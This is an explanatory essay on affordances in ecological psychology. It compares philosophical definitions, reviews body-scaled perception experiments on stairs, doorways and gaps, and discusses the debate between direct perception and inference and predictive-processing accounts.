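In *Affordances as Properties of the Animal-Environment System* (2003), Stoffregen proposes that an affordance is an emergent property of the animal and its environment taken together. The ledge has a height and the adult has a leg length, but the affordance is a further property that depends on how the two compare, and only the pair has it. Stoffregen argued that perception has to tell an animal what *it* can do. Seeing that a ledge suits people with legs of a certain length would not help the adult unless she also knew the length of her own legs. His definition has two drawbacks. It rules out affordances that exist before the animals do, so Stoffregen cannot use Reed's explanation. It also implies that two adults of the same size who look at the ledge perceive two different affordances, because each forms a different system with it, whereas Gibson wanted to allow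 that two children can perceive the common affordance of a toy.

Anthony Chemero's definition, also from 2003, makes an affordance a relation between an animal's abilities and features of its situation. He wrote it as

Affords-φ(feature, ability),

where φ is the action. Koutamanis (2025) groups Chemero's view with Stoffregen's as relational, but the two differ in what they compare. Stoffregen's formula can use body measurements, while Chemero's requires abilities. Vetter gives a reason for preferring abilities: a stair doesn't afford climbing to someone whose legs are long enough but who can't lift them. The danger in Chemero's definition is circularity. If the ability to sit is simply the ability to use things that afford sitting, then the definition explains nothing. One can avoid the circle by describing the ability in terms of leg length, strength, balance and the movement of the joints,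 all of which one can measure away from any ledge.

Vetter argues that an affordance is not identical to any of these measurements, such as the height of the ledge or its ratio to the length of the leg, using examples in which people perceive an affordance but not its physical basis. Milk nourishes people partly because it contains lactose, but nobody sees the lactose. A drinker goes by colour and texture, which indicate that the milk is nourishing but don't make it so. Foods with different chemistry can also offer the same nourishment. A concept that groups things by affordance may therefore include things with different compositions, even though composition helps to determine whether each thing belongs.

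### A logic of affordances

Gruszczyński, Menchón and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Logic of Affordances*, treat an affordance as a relation between an actor, an object and an environment. For any action, such as sitting, the affordance φ is a set of triples:

φ ⊆ A × O × E.

The triple (a, o, e) belongs to φ if object o affords the action to actor a in environment e. Including the environment is useful because a low roof over the ledge would stop the adult from sitting there, although neither she nor the ledge had changed. Gruszczyński and colleagues decline to say what affordances really are, so their logic doesn't favour any of the four definitions, but it helps to show what each one implies.

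Their possibility operator picks out the cases in which at least one member of a group can perform the action, and their sufficiency operator picks out those in which every member can. In their example, some dog can fetch some stick in one park, and any dog can fetch any stick in another. On Vetter's reading, Turvey's definition applies the possibility operator to all actors, so the ledge affords sitting if even one adult can sit on it. Reed would need something between the two operators, such as a requirement that enough members of a population can perform the action to affect the population's survival. If "affords sitting to humans" meant only that some human can sit there, one unusually tall person could make a high wall a seat for the whole species. If it meant that every human can, nothing would be a seat, because newborn babies can't sit.

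Stoffregen needs neither operator, because for him the affordance belongs to the whole triple. Chemero's definition replaces the individuals with their abilities and features, which implies that any two actors with the same abilities have the same affordances in the same situation. Gruszczyński and colleagues test this with the example of two basketball players who are both 181 centimetres tall and have professional agility, but only one of whom can dunk. They suggest the other may have a hidden problem, such as a knee injury. Chemero could reply that the players' abilities were never the same and that the description of them left out the knee.

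Even an incomplete list of properties can limit which triples belong to φ. Gruszczyński and colleagues call two actors indiscernible if all their recorded properties match, and they define indiscernible objects and environments the same way. A triple certainly belongs to φ if every triple indiscernible from it belongs, and possibly belongs if at least one does. Someone who knows only the players' height and agility can conclude that either of them may be able to dunk. In the prediction-based account's terms, height and agility are not a summary statistic for dunking, because they leave out something that affects it.

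The table applies the four definitions to the ledge.

| Definition | What has the affordance | The adult and the toddler | Before any animal could sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turvey's disposition | The ledge | The ledge affords sitting because adults exist; the toddler lacks the matching ability | No affordance |
| Reed's resource | The ledge, for a population | The ledge affords sitting to humans in general | An affordance that no animal uses yet |
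| Stoffregen's emergent property | The animal and environment together | The ledge and the adult have it; the ledge and the toddler don't | No affordance |
| Chemero's relation | Neither side alone | The relation holds for the adult's abilities and not for the toddler's | No affordance |

When the toddler grows up, she too will be able to sit on the ledge. On Turvey's account, she will have gained an ability and the ledge will not have changed, while on Stoffregen's and Chemero's accounts, a new affordance will have come into existence.

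Vetter thinks that the choice between such descriptions is largely verbal. She compares the case to a key and a door. The key has its own shape, and the key and the door together make it possible for the key to open the door, which gives the key the power to open that door. If a locksmith changes the lock, the key loses the power without changing itself. Likewise, if the adult and the ledge together make sitting possible, then this adult can sit on the ledge, and so somebody can. Only the ledge's own contribution could exist without any animals. Vetter's view is persuasive even for the last column of the table, where the definitions seem to differ most. All sides can agree that the ledge was already 45 centimetres high, that no animal could yet sit on it, and that one with suitable legs could have.

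The choice has practical consequences for anyone recording affordances. According to *Agent-Exploitation Affordances* (Dussard, Clodic and Sarthou, 2026), some knowledge bases for robots attach an affordance to the object, so that a mug has "pourability", while others record that a particular agent can grasp a particular mug. The second kind of record needs updating whenever the agent's abilities change. Dussard and colleagues extend the second approach to cooperation, in which one agent gains new possibilities through another. For example, a toddler too short to climb onto the ledge can still get there if she can ask an adult to lift her.

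On every definition, whether a particular animal can perform an action depends on both its body and its surroundings, and either may be uninformative without the other. Suppose that a ledge is either 20 or 45 centimetres high and the person beside it is either a toddler or an adult, with all four combinations equally likely, and that the low ledge is a comfortable seat only for the toddler and the high one only for the adult. Knowing only the ledge's height, or only the person's size, gives zero bits of information about whether the person has a comfortable seat. Knowing both gives one bit, which settles the question. Real cases are usually less extreme. For example, a ledge three metres high is a comfortable seat for nobody, so its height alone is enough to settle the question.

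## How well do people perceive what their bodies can do, and from what information?

Whether an adult can sit on a ledge depends on the ledge's height and the length of her legs, which are usually out of sight when she looks at the ledge. Gibson thought she could see whether the ledge was low enough without remembering her leg length and comparing the two, because the light reaching her eyes already relates the ledge to her body. Psychologists have tested this idea since the 1980s by asking people whether they could climb stairs or fit through doorways, sometimes after putting blocks under their feet or secretly raising the floor.

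### The ambient optic array

Surfaces absorb some of the light that strikes them and reflect the rest. The reflected light bounces between surfaces until it fills the air, so light arrives from all directions at any point where an eye could be. This light differs by direction because the surfaces differ in slope, texture and colour. Gibson called this structured light the *ambient optic array*. Lobo, Heras-Escribano and Travieso (2018), in *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology*, give the example of a room full of fog. Plenty of light reaches the eye, but a person in the room can't see the walls because the light is the same from every direction.

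As an observer moves, most of the array changes, but some features of it, called *invariants*, stay the same. For example, a box on a tiled floor looks bigger as the observer walks towards it, but it covers the same number of tiles.

A pattern in the array *specifies* a fact about the environment if the pattern occurs only when that fact holds. Such a pattern gives an observer enough information to remove all uncertainty about the fact, just as a perfectly reliable report of a coin toss removes all uncertainty about the result. Several patterns may specify the same fact.

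Textbooks on vision usually argue that the brain has to add knowledge of its own, because infinitely many scenes could produce the same image. A small object nearby, for instance, can look just like a large one far away. In *Information is where you find it*, the psychologist William Warren replies that animals don't live among all the scenes that are logically possible. Gravity keeps most things on the ground, for example. Under the conditions in which a species lives, a pattern in the image may have only one possible cause.

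His clearest example is an African fish, *Gnathonemus petersii*, that surrounds itself with a weak electric field. Nearby objects distort the field and cast a blurred electrical "shadow" on the fish's skin. The shadow's width depends on the object's size and distance, and its strength depends on these and on the material. But the slope of the shadow's edge divided by its peak strength depends almost entirely on distance. When researchers trained these fish to swim to the nearer of two objects, their choices closely followed this ratio. Perfect metal spheres are an exception, since a sphere at 3 centimetres produces the same ratio as a cube at 4.5 centimetres. As predicted, the fish judged the sphere to be 1.5 centimetres farther away than it was. Such spheres are rare where the fish lives, so the ratio specifies distance in its natural habitat.

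Warren attributes to Gibson the hypothesis that every property an animal can perceive is specified by some pattern, however complex. It is hard to see what could refute this, because when researchers fail to find the pattern, a defender can say they haven't looked hard enough. Claims about particular patterns are much easier to test, because an experimenter can change the pattern without changing the object and see whether people's judgments change.

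### Eye height as a unit of measurement

The pattern researchers have tested most in this way involves the horizon. On level ground, a horizontal line from the observer's eye stays at eye height, E, so it meets every upright object at height E, whatever the distance. In the optic array, this line is the horizon. A fence whose top just reaches the horizon is therefore as high as the observer's eyes.

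The same geometry gives the height of any other object that stands on the ground. Take an object of height H at distance d. Let α be the angle from the horizon down to its base, and γ the angle from the horizon up to its top, which is negative if the top lies below the horizon. Then

tan α = E / d and tan γ = (H − E) / d.

Dividing the second equation by the first removes the distance and leaves tan γ / tan α = H/E − 1, so

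H / E = (tan α + tan γ) / tan α.

The right-hand side contains only angles, which are available in the light. The left-hand side is the object's height as a fraction of the observer's eye height.

Suppose a woman whose eyes are 160 centimetres above the ground looks at a garden wall 4 metres away. The base of the wall is 21.8° below the horizon (tan α = 0.4) and its top is 5.7° below it (tan γ = −0.1). The ratio is (0.4 − 0.1) / 0.4 = 0.75, so the wall is three-quarters of her eye height, or 120 centimetres. If she steps back to 8 metres, both tangents halve and the ratio is still 0.75. For a child beside her whose eyes are at 80 centimetres, the ratio is 1.5, because it measures the wall's height relative to the observer's own eye height.

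A similar formula gives the width G of a gap between two upright edges. If β is half the angle between the edges, then

G / E = 2 tan β / tan α.

The method can work even when the horizon is out of sight because, as Warren notes, people can find eye level from the floor, the walls and their sense of balance. But it works only if the observer and the object stand on the same level ground, so people can't use it for a shelf on a wall unless they can see where the wall meets the floor.

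The ratio is useful because eye height is a fairly constant multiple of other body measurements. It is about four times shoulder width, for example. The light gives the woman this ratio for the wall, but she has to learn from experience of her own body which ratio marks the limit for each action, such as climbing over. Psychologists call this learning calibration.

### Stairs

Warren's first experiments on affordances, published in 1984, were about climbing stairs. He asked a group of short people and a group of tall people whether they could climb steps of various heights. He took each group's limit to be the height that people judged climbable half the time. The tall group's limit was higher in centimetres, but the difference disappeared when Warren divided each limit by leg length. Lobo and colleagues report that people judged a step climbable if it was lower than about 0.88 of their leg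 length. Warren calculated leg length by subtracting sitting height from standing height, according to Thompson's *Climbability* (1999).

Warren also had a model of the body that predicted the limit:

R = L + L₁ − L₂,

where R is the highest climbable step, L the length of the whole leg, L₁ the upper leg and L₂ the lower leg. One can derive this by imagining someone with one foot on the ground and the other on a very high step. The leg on the ground is straight, so the hip is at height L. On the other side, the lower leg rises from the step to the knee, and the thigh folds back down from the knee to the hip, which puts the hip at R + L₂ − L₁. Both expressions give the height of the hip, so they must be equal. If the woman has legs 80 centimetres long, with a thigh of 35 and a lower leg of 45, her limit is 80 + 35 − 45 = 70 centimetres, or 0.875 of her leg length.

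The agreement between the model and the judgments is impressive, but the model contains only lengths. It ignores the flesh that stops a knee from folding completely and the extra height a person gains by standing on tiptoe. Warren also compared people's judgments with this calculated limit, not with the highest steps they could actually climb.

A step can be climbable but uncomfortable. Very low steps waste effort because a person has to take so many, and each very high step needs a hard push. Warren measured how much energy people used on stairs with different risers (the vertical part of a step). They used the least when the riser was about a quarter of their leg length, which would be 20 centimetres for the woman in the example. In another experiment, people looked at stairs and chose the ones they would prefer to climb, and their choices were close to this proportion. Familiarity doesn't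 easily explain these choices, because short and tall people use the same public stairs and familiarity alone should have led both groups to prefer the same height in centimetres.

*Reaching conceptual stability by re-articulating empirical and theoretical work on affordances*, a review, describes how later researchers applied the same approach to catching objects, crossing ditches and passing under barriers. But comparing tall people with short people doesn't show which body measurement matters, because tall people have longer legs, a higher eye level and longer arms. To separate the effects of these differences, an experimenter has to change one without changing the others.

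### Doorways and a false floor

In 1987, William Warren and Suzanne Whang ran three experiments on walking through gaps. They first asked large and small adults to walk naturally through openings between 35 and 70 centimetres wide. Large people started turning their shoulders at wider openings than small people did, but both groups started when the opening was about 1.3 times as wide as their shoulders.

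In the second experiment, people only looked at the openings and said whether they could walk straight through without turning. Some stood still 5 metres away and looked with one eye through a screen that restricted their view. Others used both eyes and walked from 7 metres away to 5. The limit was 1.16 shoulder widths for both groups under both viewing conditions. A person with shoulders 40 centimetres wide would therefore start turning at 52 centimetres but would judge openings down to about 46 centimetres passable. Warren suggests the difference came from the instructions, since people are more cautious when told to "walk naturally" than when asked whether they could "walk straight through".

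Because shoulder width is about a quarter of eye height, 1.16 shoulder widths is 0.29 of eye height. If people were using the horizon, changing their apparent eye height should change their answers. So in the third experiment Warren and Whang raised the floor on the far side of the screen without telling the participants. This brought the base of the opening closer to the horizon, which made α smaller and the ratio G/E larger, so a given opening should have looked wider in relation to the body. Suppose the false floor was 20 centimetres high and the observer's eyes were 160 centimetres above the real one. Her eyes would be 140 centimetres above the floor she could see, and her limit should fall from about 46 centimetres to about 41.

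Participants accepted narrower openings when the floor was raised. Their limit was an opening 0.29 times as wide as their height above the visible floor, compared with 0.28 when the floor was flat. This is strong evidence that people use the geometry of the horizon, because neither the openings nor the participants' shoulders had changed.

Inference could also explain the result of the false-floor experiment. Someone could calculate the width of the opening from the formula G = 2E tan β / tan α, using her usual eye height of 160 centimetres for E, and divide it by the shoulder width she remembers. The false floor would lower her limit to the same 41 centimetres. The experiment therefore can't settle whether the mind does anything like this, which is part of a long argument about whether perception is direct.

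These experiments also don't show that people lack a concept of height or width apart from what they can do. Participants had to say whether they could get through an opening, and any sensible answer depends on their shoulder width. They could presumably also have said which of two openings was wider, or guessed the width in centimetres.

### Gaps without the horizon

Eye height doesn't help a flying animal judge gaps. Ravi, Warren and colleagues had small, medium and large bumblebees fly through gaps of different widths. A bumblebee's body is about half as long as its wingspan, so it can get through a narrow gap by flying sideways. Larger bees began to turn sideways at wider gaps, but bees of all sizes began to turn when the gap was about 2 wingspans wide. They touched the edges more often when the gap was narrower relative to their wingspan.

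Before entering a narrow gap, a bee hovers in front of it and swings from side to side. It swings more often when the gap is narrower, making two passes when the gap is about two wingspans wide and ten when it is less than one. Warren thinks the bee measures the gap this way. A hovering animal tilts its body to move sideways, and for small tilts its sideways acceleration is the tilt in radians multiplied by gravitational acceleration. A bee that starts from rest and holds a tilt of 0.1 radians (about 6°) for a fifth of a second reaches about 20 centimetres per second. If an edge straight in front of it then moves across its view at 2 radians per second, the edge must be about 10 centimetres away. The distances and directions of both edges give the width of the gap. The bee can probably sense its tilt through hairs on its neck, because its head stays level while its body rolls.

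The calculation shows that enough information is available, and the swinging suggests that bees use it. In a more direct test, similar to the false floor, researchers could move the edges of the gap as the bee swings and see whether it misjudges the width.

The bee results also make it less plausible that judging a gap by one's own size requires a concept of width in metres, or any concept at all. But they make body-scaled perception weaker evidence about human concepts, because if a bee can respond to gaps in units of its wingspan without a concept of a gap, then people's success with doorways doesn't show how they classify doorways in thought.

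### What happens when the body changes?

Raising the floor changes the visual information but not the body. In experiments published in 1987, Leonard Mark changed both by having people wear blocks 10 centimetres high on their feet. He asked them about surfaces to sit on and steps to climb.

The blocks affect sitting and climbing differently. The woman whose eyes are normally at 160 centimetres has them at 170 when she stands on the blocks. The highest seat she can use also rises by 10 centimetres, because her legs are in effect 10 centimetres longer. But the highest step she can climb is still 70 centimetres, because the block under the foot on the step cancels out the block under the foot on the ground.

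If she kept using her old ratios, she would misjudge both limits. Her climbing limit of 70 centimetres was 0.44 of her old eye height. At her new eye height of 170 centimetres, the same ratio gives a limit of about 74, so she would accept some steps that are too high for her. She would also reject some seats she could now use, because the old ratio would raise her limit for seats by only about half the height of the blocks. No single correction to her sense of her own height would fix both errors, so she has to adjust each limit separately.

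Mark's participants quickly adjusted their judgments, so people are not tied to a permanent ratio between eye height and action, though that ratio may be a good guide while the body stays the same. Warren describes similar adjustments in locusts and people. After each moult, locusts learn by walking over gaps how far their larger bodies can step. People learn how narrow a gap they can squeeze through by squeezing through gaps.

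That last example depends on how much the body compresses as well as on its size. Franchak and Adolph's *Affordances as Probabilistic Functions* reports weekly measurements of a pregnant woman who squeezed sideways through doorways. The narrowest doorway she could manage became wider as her belly grew and narrower after she gave birth. But at every session she got through doorways narrower than the measured depth of her torso, because her body compressed. Their other work found that the torsos of adults who weren't pregnant compress by 3 to 4 centimetres, which measuring a person standing still would not show.

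### Strength, flexibility and skill

Strength and flexibility might matter for stairs, just as compression matters for doorways. Konczak, Meeuwsen and Cress tested this in 1992 by comparing young and older adults, and found that the older adults' step-height limit was lower relative to leg length. In 1991, Meeuwsen had found that this ratio was higher than usual in women with very flexible joints. Thompson takes these studies to mean that ageing adults judge a step by their body dimensions and also by how strong and flexible they feel.

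In the prediction-based account, the ratio of step height to leg length is approximately a summary statistic for climbing among healthy young adults. It combines two measurements into one number and loses little information about whether a person can climb the step. The ratio is not enough across all ages, because people with legs of the same length may differ in strength.

The finding also bears on how to define an affordance. *Affordance Boundaries Are Defined by Dynamic Capabilities of Parkour Athletes* (Croft and Bertram, 2017) cites Chemero's remark that body size is a convenient substitute for ability but rarely a good one. Croft and Bertram studied eleven experienced athletes in parkour, a sport in which people run, climb and jump across walls and other obstacles. The athletes stepped off boxes between 0.6 and 2.3 metres high and landed either on two feet or with a roll. Heavier athletes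 and those with less explosive leg power tended to switch to a roll at lower heights. This supports the view that limits depend on ability, though the sample was small. Croft and Bertram also observed that both kinds of landing worked from the lower boxes, so a change in what someone does isn't always a sign that the old way has become impossible.

People who turn their shoulders at a doorway 1.3 times their shoulder width could have walked straight through a slightly narrower one. They need some of the extra room because they sway as they walk, and some may be a safety margin. Franchak and Adolph report that people's judgments match the width they need more closely than they match shoulder width. So people take some account of how they move, and the shoulder ratio only approximates what they perceive.

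### Where does an action stop being possible?

Warren's approach assumes a *critical point*, a value of the body-scaled measure at which the action changes from possible to impossible. Franchak and Adolph object that researchers locate this point in incompatible ways. Some use a person's best performance, such as the narrowest doorway they ever got through. Others use the size at which the person succeeds on 50, 67 or 75 per cent of attempts. Best performance is especially misleading for comparisons, because an erratic person's best result is further from their average than a consistent person's is.

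Franchak and Adolph propose replacing the critical point with a curve that gives the probability of success at each size. They fitted such curves to data from two people walking straight through doorways. A woman with narrow shoulders succeeded half the time at 46.6 centimetres, and a man with broad shoulders at 55.2. Her curve rose from almost certain failure to almost certain success over roughly 3 centimetres, while his took roughly 5. A very steep curve is almost the same as a critical point, but when the curve is shallow, one can't simply divide the environment into things that do and don't afford the action.

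Franchak and Adolph also fitted curves to data from 178 infants, aged 10 to 18 months, walking down slopes. The infants' age explained 41 per cent of the variation in how steep a slope they could manage, and how long they had been walking explained 60 per cent. Experienced walkers could handle steeper slopes than beginners, but their results were just as variable near their own limits.

When the chance of success follows a curve, a person who sees that she has an even chance of getting through still has to decide whether to try, and that depends on the consequences of failure. Franchak and Adolph describe experiments in which 17-month-old infants, students and people over 65 were all more cautious on narrow ledges, where they might fall, than in doorways, where they might only get stuck. So someone who refuses to cross a ledge may have perceived her chances correctly and decided that they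 weren't good enough. In another study, people judged whether they could catch a fly ball by the best catches they could make, so they were accurate if that is the limit, but overconfident if the limit is what they managed half the time.

People's judgments can be in proportion to their bodies and still be wrong. In *Mind the Gap*, children, teenagers and adults in virtual reality judged how wide a gap they could step across, and the researchers compared their answers with each person's longest step. Children overestimated by 9 per cent on average, teenagers by 24 per cent and adults by 29 per cent. The average overestimate fell from 26 per cent when the gap appeared at ground level to 15 per cent when it appeared 15 metres up. Some of the error may come from the equipment, since distances often look shorter in a headset. But the result shows a weakness in the method, used since the stair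 studies, of dividing people's judgments by their body measurements. If everyone overestimated their step by the same percentage, dividing the answers by step length would still remove the difference between tall and short people. Agreement between groups therefore shows that people judge in proportion to their bodies, but researchers have to test what people can actually do to find out whether those judgments are correct.

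## Is perceiving an affordance a kind of prediction?

The false-floor experiment left open whether people detect a ratio in the light or work out the answer from what they know about their bodies. Gibson believed they detect it. He called perception *direct*, meaning that it does not depend on inference, memory or an inner picture. Many neuroscientists now think the brain perceives by making predictions. On their view, seeing that you can grasp a mug means predicting what would happen if you tried. If they are right, affordances may belong in a prediction-based account of the mind.

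### Perception without inference

An entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of an ant that comes across some honey. If the ant relied on inference, it would have to identify the honey, remember that honey contains sugar and that sugar is edible, and conclude that the honey is edible. If it perceives directly that the honey is edible, it can skip these steps.

In *Direct Perception*, Michaels and Carello (1981) trace the usual belief that perception requires inference to the assumption that the eye takes snapshots. A single photograph of a car doesn't show whether the car is going forwards or backwards, so a theory that starts from still images has to add memory to explain how we see motion. But the eye receives light continuously, and the way the light changes can itself be informative.

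David Lee worked out a well-known example in the 1970s. Suppose an object of width S approaches the eye at a constant speed v and is now at distance D. If it looks small, it covers an angle of about θ = S/D radians, and this angle grows at a rate of Sv/D². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives

θ / (dθ/dt) = D / v,

which is the time left until the object arrives. A ball 20 centimetres wide that is 20 metres away and approaching at 10 metres per second covers 0.01 radians, and the angle grows by 0.005 radians per second. The ratio is 2 seconds. An animal sensitive to this ratio could get out of the way in time without estimating the ball's size, distance or speed.

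### Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection

In *How direct is visual perception?* (1981), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argue that Gibson's theory is either empty or a version of the one he rejected. They begin with the art historian Bernard Berenson, who could tell a genuine Leonardo by looking at it. All genuine Leonardos share the property of having been painted by Leonardo. If any property can be an "invariant" and any process can count as picking it up, we can say that Berenson picked up this property. That explains nothing, because the same answer works for shoes or anything else people recognise.

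Gibson therefore needed to limit what an animal can pick up, and Fodor and Pylyshyn considered several possible limits. One was to allow only "ecological" properties, but Gibson's only test for these seems to be that animals can perceive them. Another was to allow only properties, such as a surface's texture, that laws of nature connect with patterns in light. This would rule out the property of having been painted by Leonardo, but it would also rule out most affordances. For example, a plum, a loaf and a herring are all edible, but they have no common effect on light.

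Fodor and Pylyshyn based their own limit on an experimental method. When two things normally occur together, separating them can show which one an animal detects. People see an object when a hologram reproduces the light from it without the object being there, but they see nothing when an object is in front of them in the dark. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that people detect the light and must infer the layout of their surroundings from it, using knowledge, usually unconscious, of how the two go together.

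Gibson answered that people pick up the *information* in the light. But Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that by "information" he meant only a correlation between light and surroundings. Cells in the eye can respond to a wavelength, but not to its correlation with the colour of a surface. A bird that flies into a window may receive the same light as a person who walks around it. Fodor and Pylyshyn said the two act differently because people know more about windows.

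Mistakes are also a problem for Gibson. If "directly perceiving that a mushroom is edible" implies that the mushroom is edible, someone who mistakes a poisonous mushroom for an edible one must be doing something other than directly perceiving. Fodor and Pylyshyn found it inconceivable that correct perception and misperception work by different mechanisms. On their own theory, both come from inference, which sometimes goes wrong.

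They did concede that no theory can do without some direct detection, because every inference has to start from something that one hasn't inferred.

### The reply from ecological psychology

Michael Turvey, Robert Shaw, Edward Reed and William Mace published a long reply later that year. They objected first to the examples, arguing that identifying a Leonardo is a judgment, whereas Gibson wanted to explain the perception that guides running, climbing and sitting upright. "Shoe" doesn't name an affordance either, they said, although a shoe can be grasped or thrown. They saw no more need for an image of the ground to explain how an animal sees the ground than to explain how it runs on it. They accepted that people make inferences but reserved the word "perception" for what natural laws can explain.

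They then argued that inference cannot explain where an animal's first hypotheses come from. An animal that infers an obstacle from a pattern of light must already have some hypothesis about obstacles. If it got that hypothesis by inference, it needed an earlier hypothesis, and so on without end. They thought the regress could stop only if a benevolent creator had provided the first hypotheses.

Their positive account uses the example of the marsh periwinkle, a snail that climbs plant stems just before the tide comes in. They suggested that the snail responds to a pattern of light that comes only from upright, opaque surfaces of at least a certain height. In its habitat, such surfaces are stems that it can climb. One law connects the light with the surface and another connects the surface with climbing, so the light specifies something climbable. Each law has to hold only within the snail's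 niche.

The best-known example from Turvey and his colleagues is a shark. Adrianus Kalmijn had shown that small sharks can find a flatfish buried in sand by the weak electric field around its body. The sharks will also dig for buried electrodes that produce a similar field. Such a field can have many sources in the universe, but in the shark's niche it comes from living prey. Turvey and his colleagues concluded that the field specifies something edible, so the shark doesn't need to infer that a fish is there.

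The electrodes show that the shark detects the field and not the fish, just as the hologram shows that people detect the light and not the object. So Fodor and Pylyshyn were right about what the senses respond to, and right that illusions are good evidence about perception. But it doesn't follow that the shark makes an inference. Its nerves might connect the field to digging as simply as a tick's nerves connect warmth to boring into skin. Fodor and Pylyshyn called inference the only available explanation of how perceivers get from light to their surroundings, but for simple animals it was not the only one.

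The appeal to laws within a niche keeps Gibson's theory from being empty, because one can search the seabed for other sources of the field. But the theory could become empty again if its defenders redrew the niche to exclude every exception they found. The appeal to laws also does little to explain mistakes. Luis Favela and Anthony Chemero argue that the problem of illusion dissolves once one considers how a creature engages with its surroundings through perception and action. A shark that digs up an electrode will soon find that it can't eat it, but this only explains how the mistake ends, not why it happened.

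The regress argument is weaker than it looks, because natural selection can favour animals whose nervous systems happen to respond as though a useful assumption were true. Such an animal starts life with something that functions as a hypothesis but came from neither an inference nor a creator. So Turvey and his colleagues showed that successful action doesn't always require inference, not that inference is impossible in perception.

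### When the information is less than certain

Few regularities in human life are as reliable as the shark's electric field. *General ecological information supports engagement with affordances for ‘higher’ cognition* (Bruineberg, Chemero and Rietveld, 2018) widens Gibson's notion of information to include any regularity in which one aspect of the environment makes another likely. Its example is a colleague who makes coffee every morning and leaves it in a thermos, except when he is ill. No law connects the thermos with coffee, but people reach for it with good reason. Similarly, the shadow of a hawk is informative about a hawk overhead, even though a kite occasionally casts a similar one.

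This extends the theory to much more of human life, but it gives up the guarantee that specification provided. If x is the thermos and y is the coffee in it, P(y | x) is high but less than 1. Reaching for the thermos then looks much like acting on a prediction, although Bruineberg and colleagues deny that the person needs an inner representation of the coffee.

### Affordances in predictive processing

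According to *predictive processing*, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and reduces any error, either by changing its predictions or by moving the body so that the predicted input arrives. To grasp a mug, for instance, the brain predicts how the hand will feel when it closes on the handle, and the muscles move the hand to make that prediction true. Perceiving that the mug is graspable would then mean having a prediction ready that if the hand reaches for the handle and closes, it will meet something solid that it can lift.

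The neuroscientist Karl Friston puts the idea in a mathematical form called the *free-energy principle*. Let o be the sensory input, s the hidden state of the world that produced it, and q(s) the probabilities that the brain gives to the possible states. The free energy is

F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − log p(o).

The first term measures how far q is from the probabilities that the brain's model, p, would give after a perfect calculation. It is never negative. The second term, −log p(o), is large when the input is improbable under the model. Improving q reduces the first term, and acting to bring about input that is more probable reduces the second. For a living thing, probable input includes the signals of a healthy body, so a thirsty person can reduce free energy by drinking.

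Before he adopted predictive processing, the philosopher Andy Clark proposed *action-oriented representations*, which describe the world and prompt an action at the same time. One of his examples was a robot, built by Maja Matarić, that found its way around by following walls. It stored each landmark as a combination of its own motion and its sensor readings. The map already consisted of things the robot did, so the robot didn't need a separate planner to convert it into instructions. Clark's proposal keeps inner representations but makes them depend on the agent's body and habits, which brings them close to what this account calls action-relative concepts.

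Jelle Bruineberg and Erik Rietveld interpret Friston's mathematics as describing how an animal reduces a mismatch between itself and its surroundings, rather than how a brain tests hypotheses like a scientist. For example, a visitor standing too close to a large painting feels uneasy and steps back until the whole picture is in view. The visitor doesn't need to represent the ideal distance, only to be ready to move in ways that ease the unease. Bruineberg and Rietveld call this the tendency towards an *optimal grip*. A skilled animal is ready for several actions at once, and this readiness is how it anticipates what will happen.

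The equation is consistent with both readings. It relates q to the hidden states of the world, whether q describes a belief in the brain or is merely a theorist's way of describing an animal that copes well.

### Do possible actions compete in the brain?

If people perceive many affordances at once, they must somehow select one to act on. Paul Cisek's *affordance competition hypothesis* is that the brain prepares several possible actions in parallel while it gathers information for choosing among them. The alternative is that it decides what to do before it plans the movement.

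Cisek and John Kalaska tested this with monkeys in an experiment published in 2005. Two targets, one red and one blue, appeared on opposite sides of a screen and then vanished. After a delay, a coloured signal in the centre showed the monkey which position to reach for. The researchers recorded from cells in the dorsal premotor cortex, an area that helps to prepare movements. Different cells there are most active for different directions of reach. During the delay, cells for both directions were active. When the signal came, activity increased in the cells for the correct direction and fell in the others. The monkeys' brains seemed to hold plans for both reaches before the signal showed which one to make.

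However, the researchers had combined recordings from many attempts. If a monkey guessed left on half of them and right on the other half, the combined recordings could show both plans even if the monkey only ever had one at a time. In 2018, Brian Dekleva, Konrad Kording and Lee Miller recorded from many cells at once in a similar task and found that activity on single attempts generally matched a plan for just one reach. So it is still uncertain whether monkeys hold both plans at once or one at a time. The experiment also doesn't show that the cells predict the result of the reach, because preparing a movement is different from representing its result.

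### Two recent theories

*Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026), which Cisek co-wrote, combines his hypothesis with predictive processing. It treats affordances as parts of a predictive model that an animal acquires by interacting with its surroundings. In this account, a visual pathway along the top of the brain specifies the available actions, while a lower pathway and the frontal cortex supply the reasons for selecting one. The animal chooses by predicting what each action will lead to, including new affordances. For example, a monkey may walk to the end of a branch because it predicts that it will be able to reach a fruit from there.

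This explains behaviour that a list of present affordances would not. The monkey can't reach the fruit at first, and walking along the branch doesn't feed it, so the walk makes sense only as a step towards something the monkey will be able to do later. But the account is a synthesis of earlier research and doesn't include an experiment for which predictive and ecological theories would give different predictions.

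In *Redefining Affordance via Computational Rationality*, Liao and Holz (2025) disagree more openly with Gibson. They distinguish *external* affordances, what a person can physically do, from *internal* affordances, what the person infers. An internal affordance consists of the person's confidence that the action will succeed and its predicted utility, or how well they expect the outcome to serve their goals. For example, most people could easily tap a stranger on the head but expect to regret it.

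They suggest that people make these estimates in two ways. Someone who sees a mug recognises features of things they have grasped before, while someone unsure about a narrow doorway imagines moving through it. The results of actual attempts correct both kinds of estimate, and with practice people rely more on recognition.

Separating external from internal affordances makes it easy to describe a mistake as a mismatch between the two. Separating confidence from utility is also useful because it explains why people are more cautious on ledges than in doorways, as Franchak and Adolph described. A person can be equally confident in both places while predicting lower utility on the ledge. But utility depends on goals, which Gibson kept out of affordances, as in his postbox example. In his terms, confidence concerns the affordance, and utility helps to explain whether the person feels drawn to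 it.

Liao and Holz support their theory with thought experiments. These show that the theory can describe many cases, but not that people calculate this way. A better test would vary the chance of success and the payoff independently and see whether each affects what people say they *can* do or only what they choose to do.

### Does prediction bring back the inner model?

Ecological psychologists reply that these theories restore the intermediary between person and environment that Gibson tried to remove, because they have the brain consult a model of the mug to find out what the hand can do. Gibson also thought of affordances as features of the environment, and a mug is just as graspable when nobody has a model of it. Pezzulo and colleagues should therefore say that the model represents affordances, not that affordances are parts of it. This corrects their wording and leaves their theory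 of how animals choose actions unchanged.

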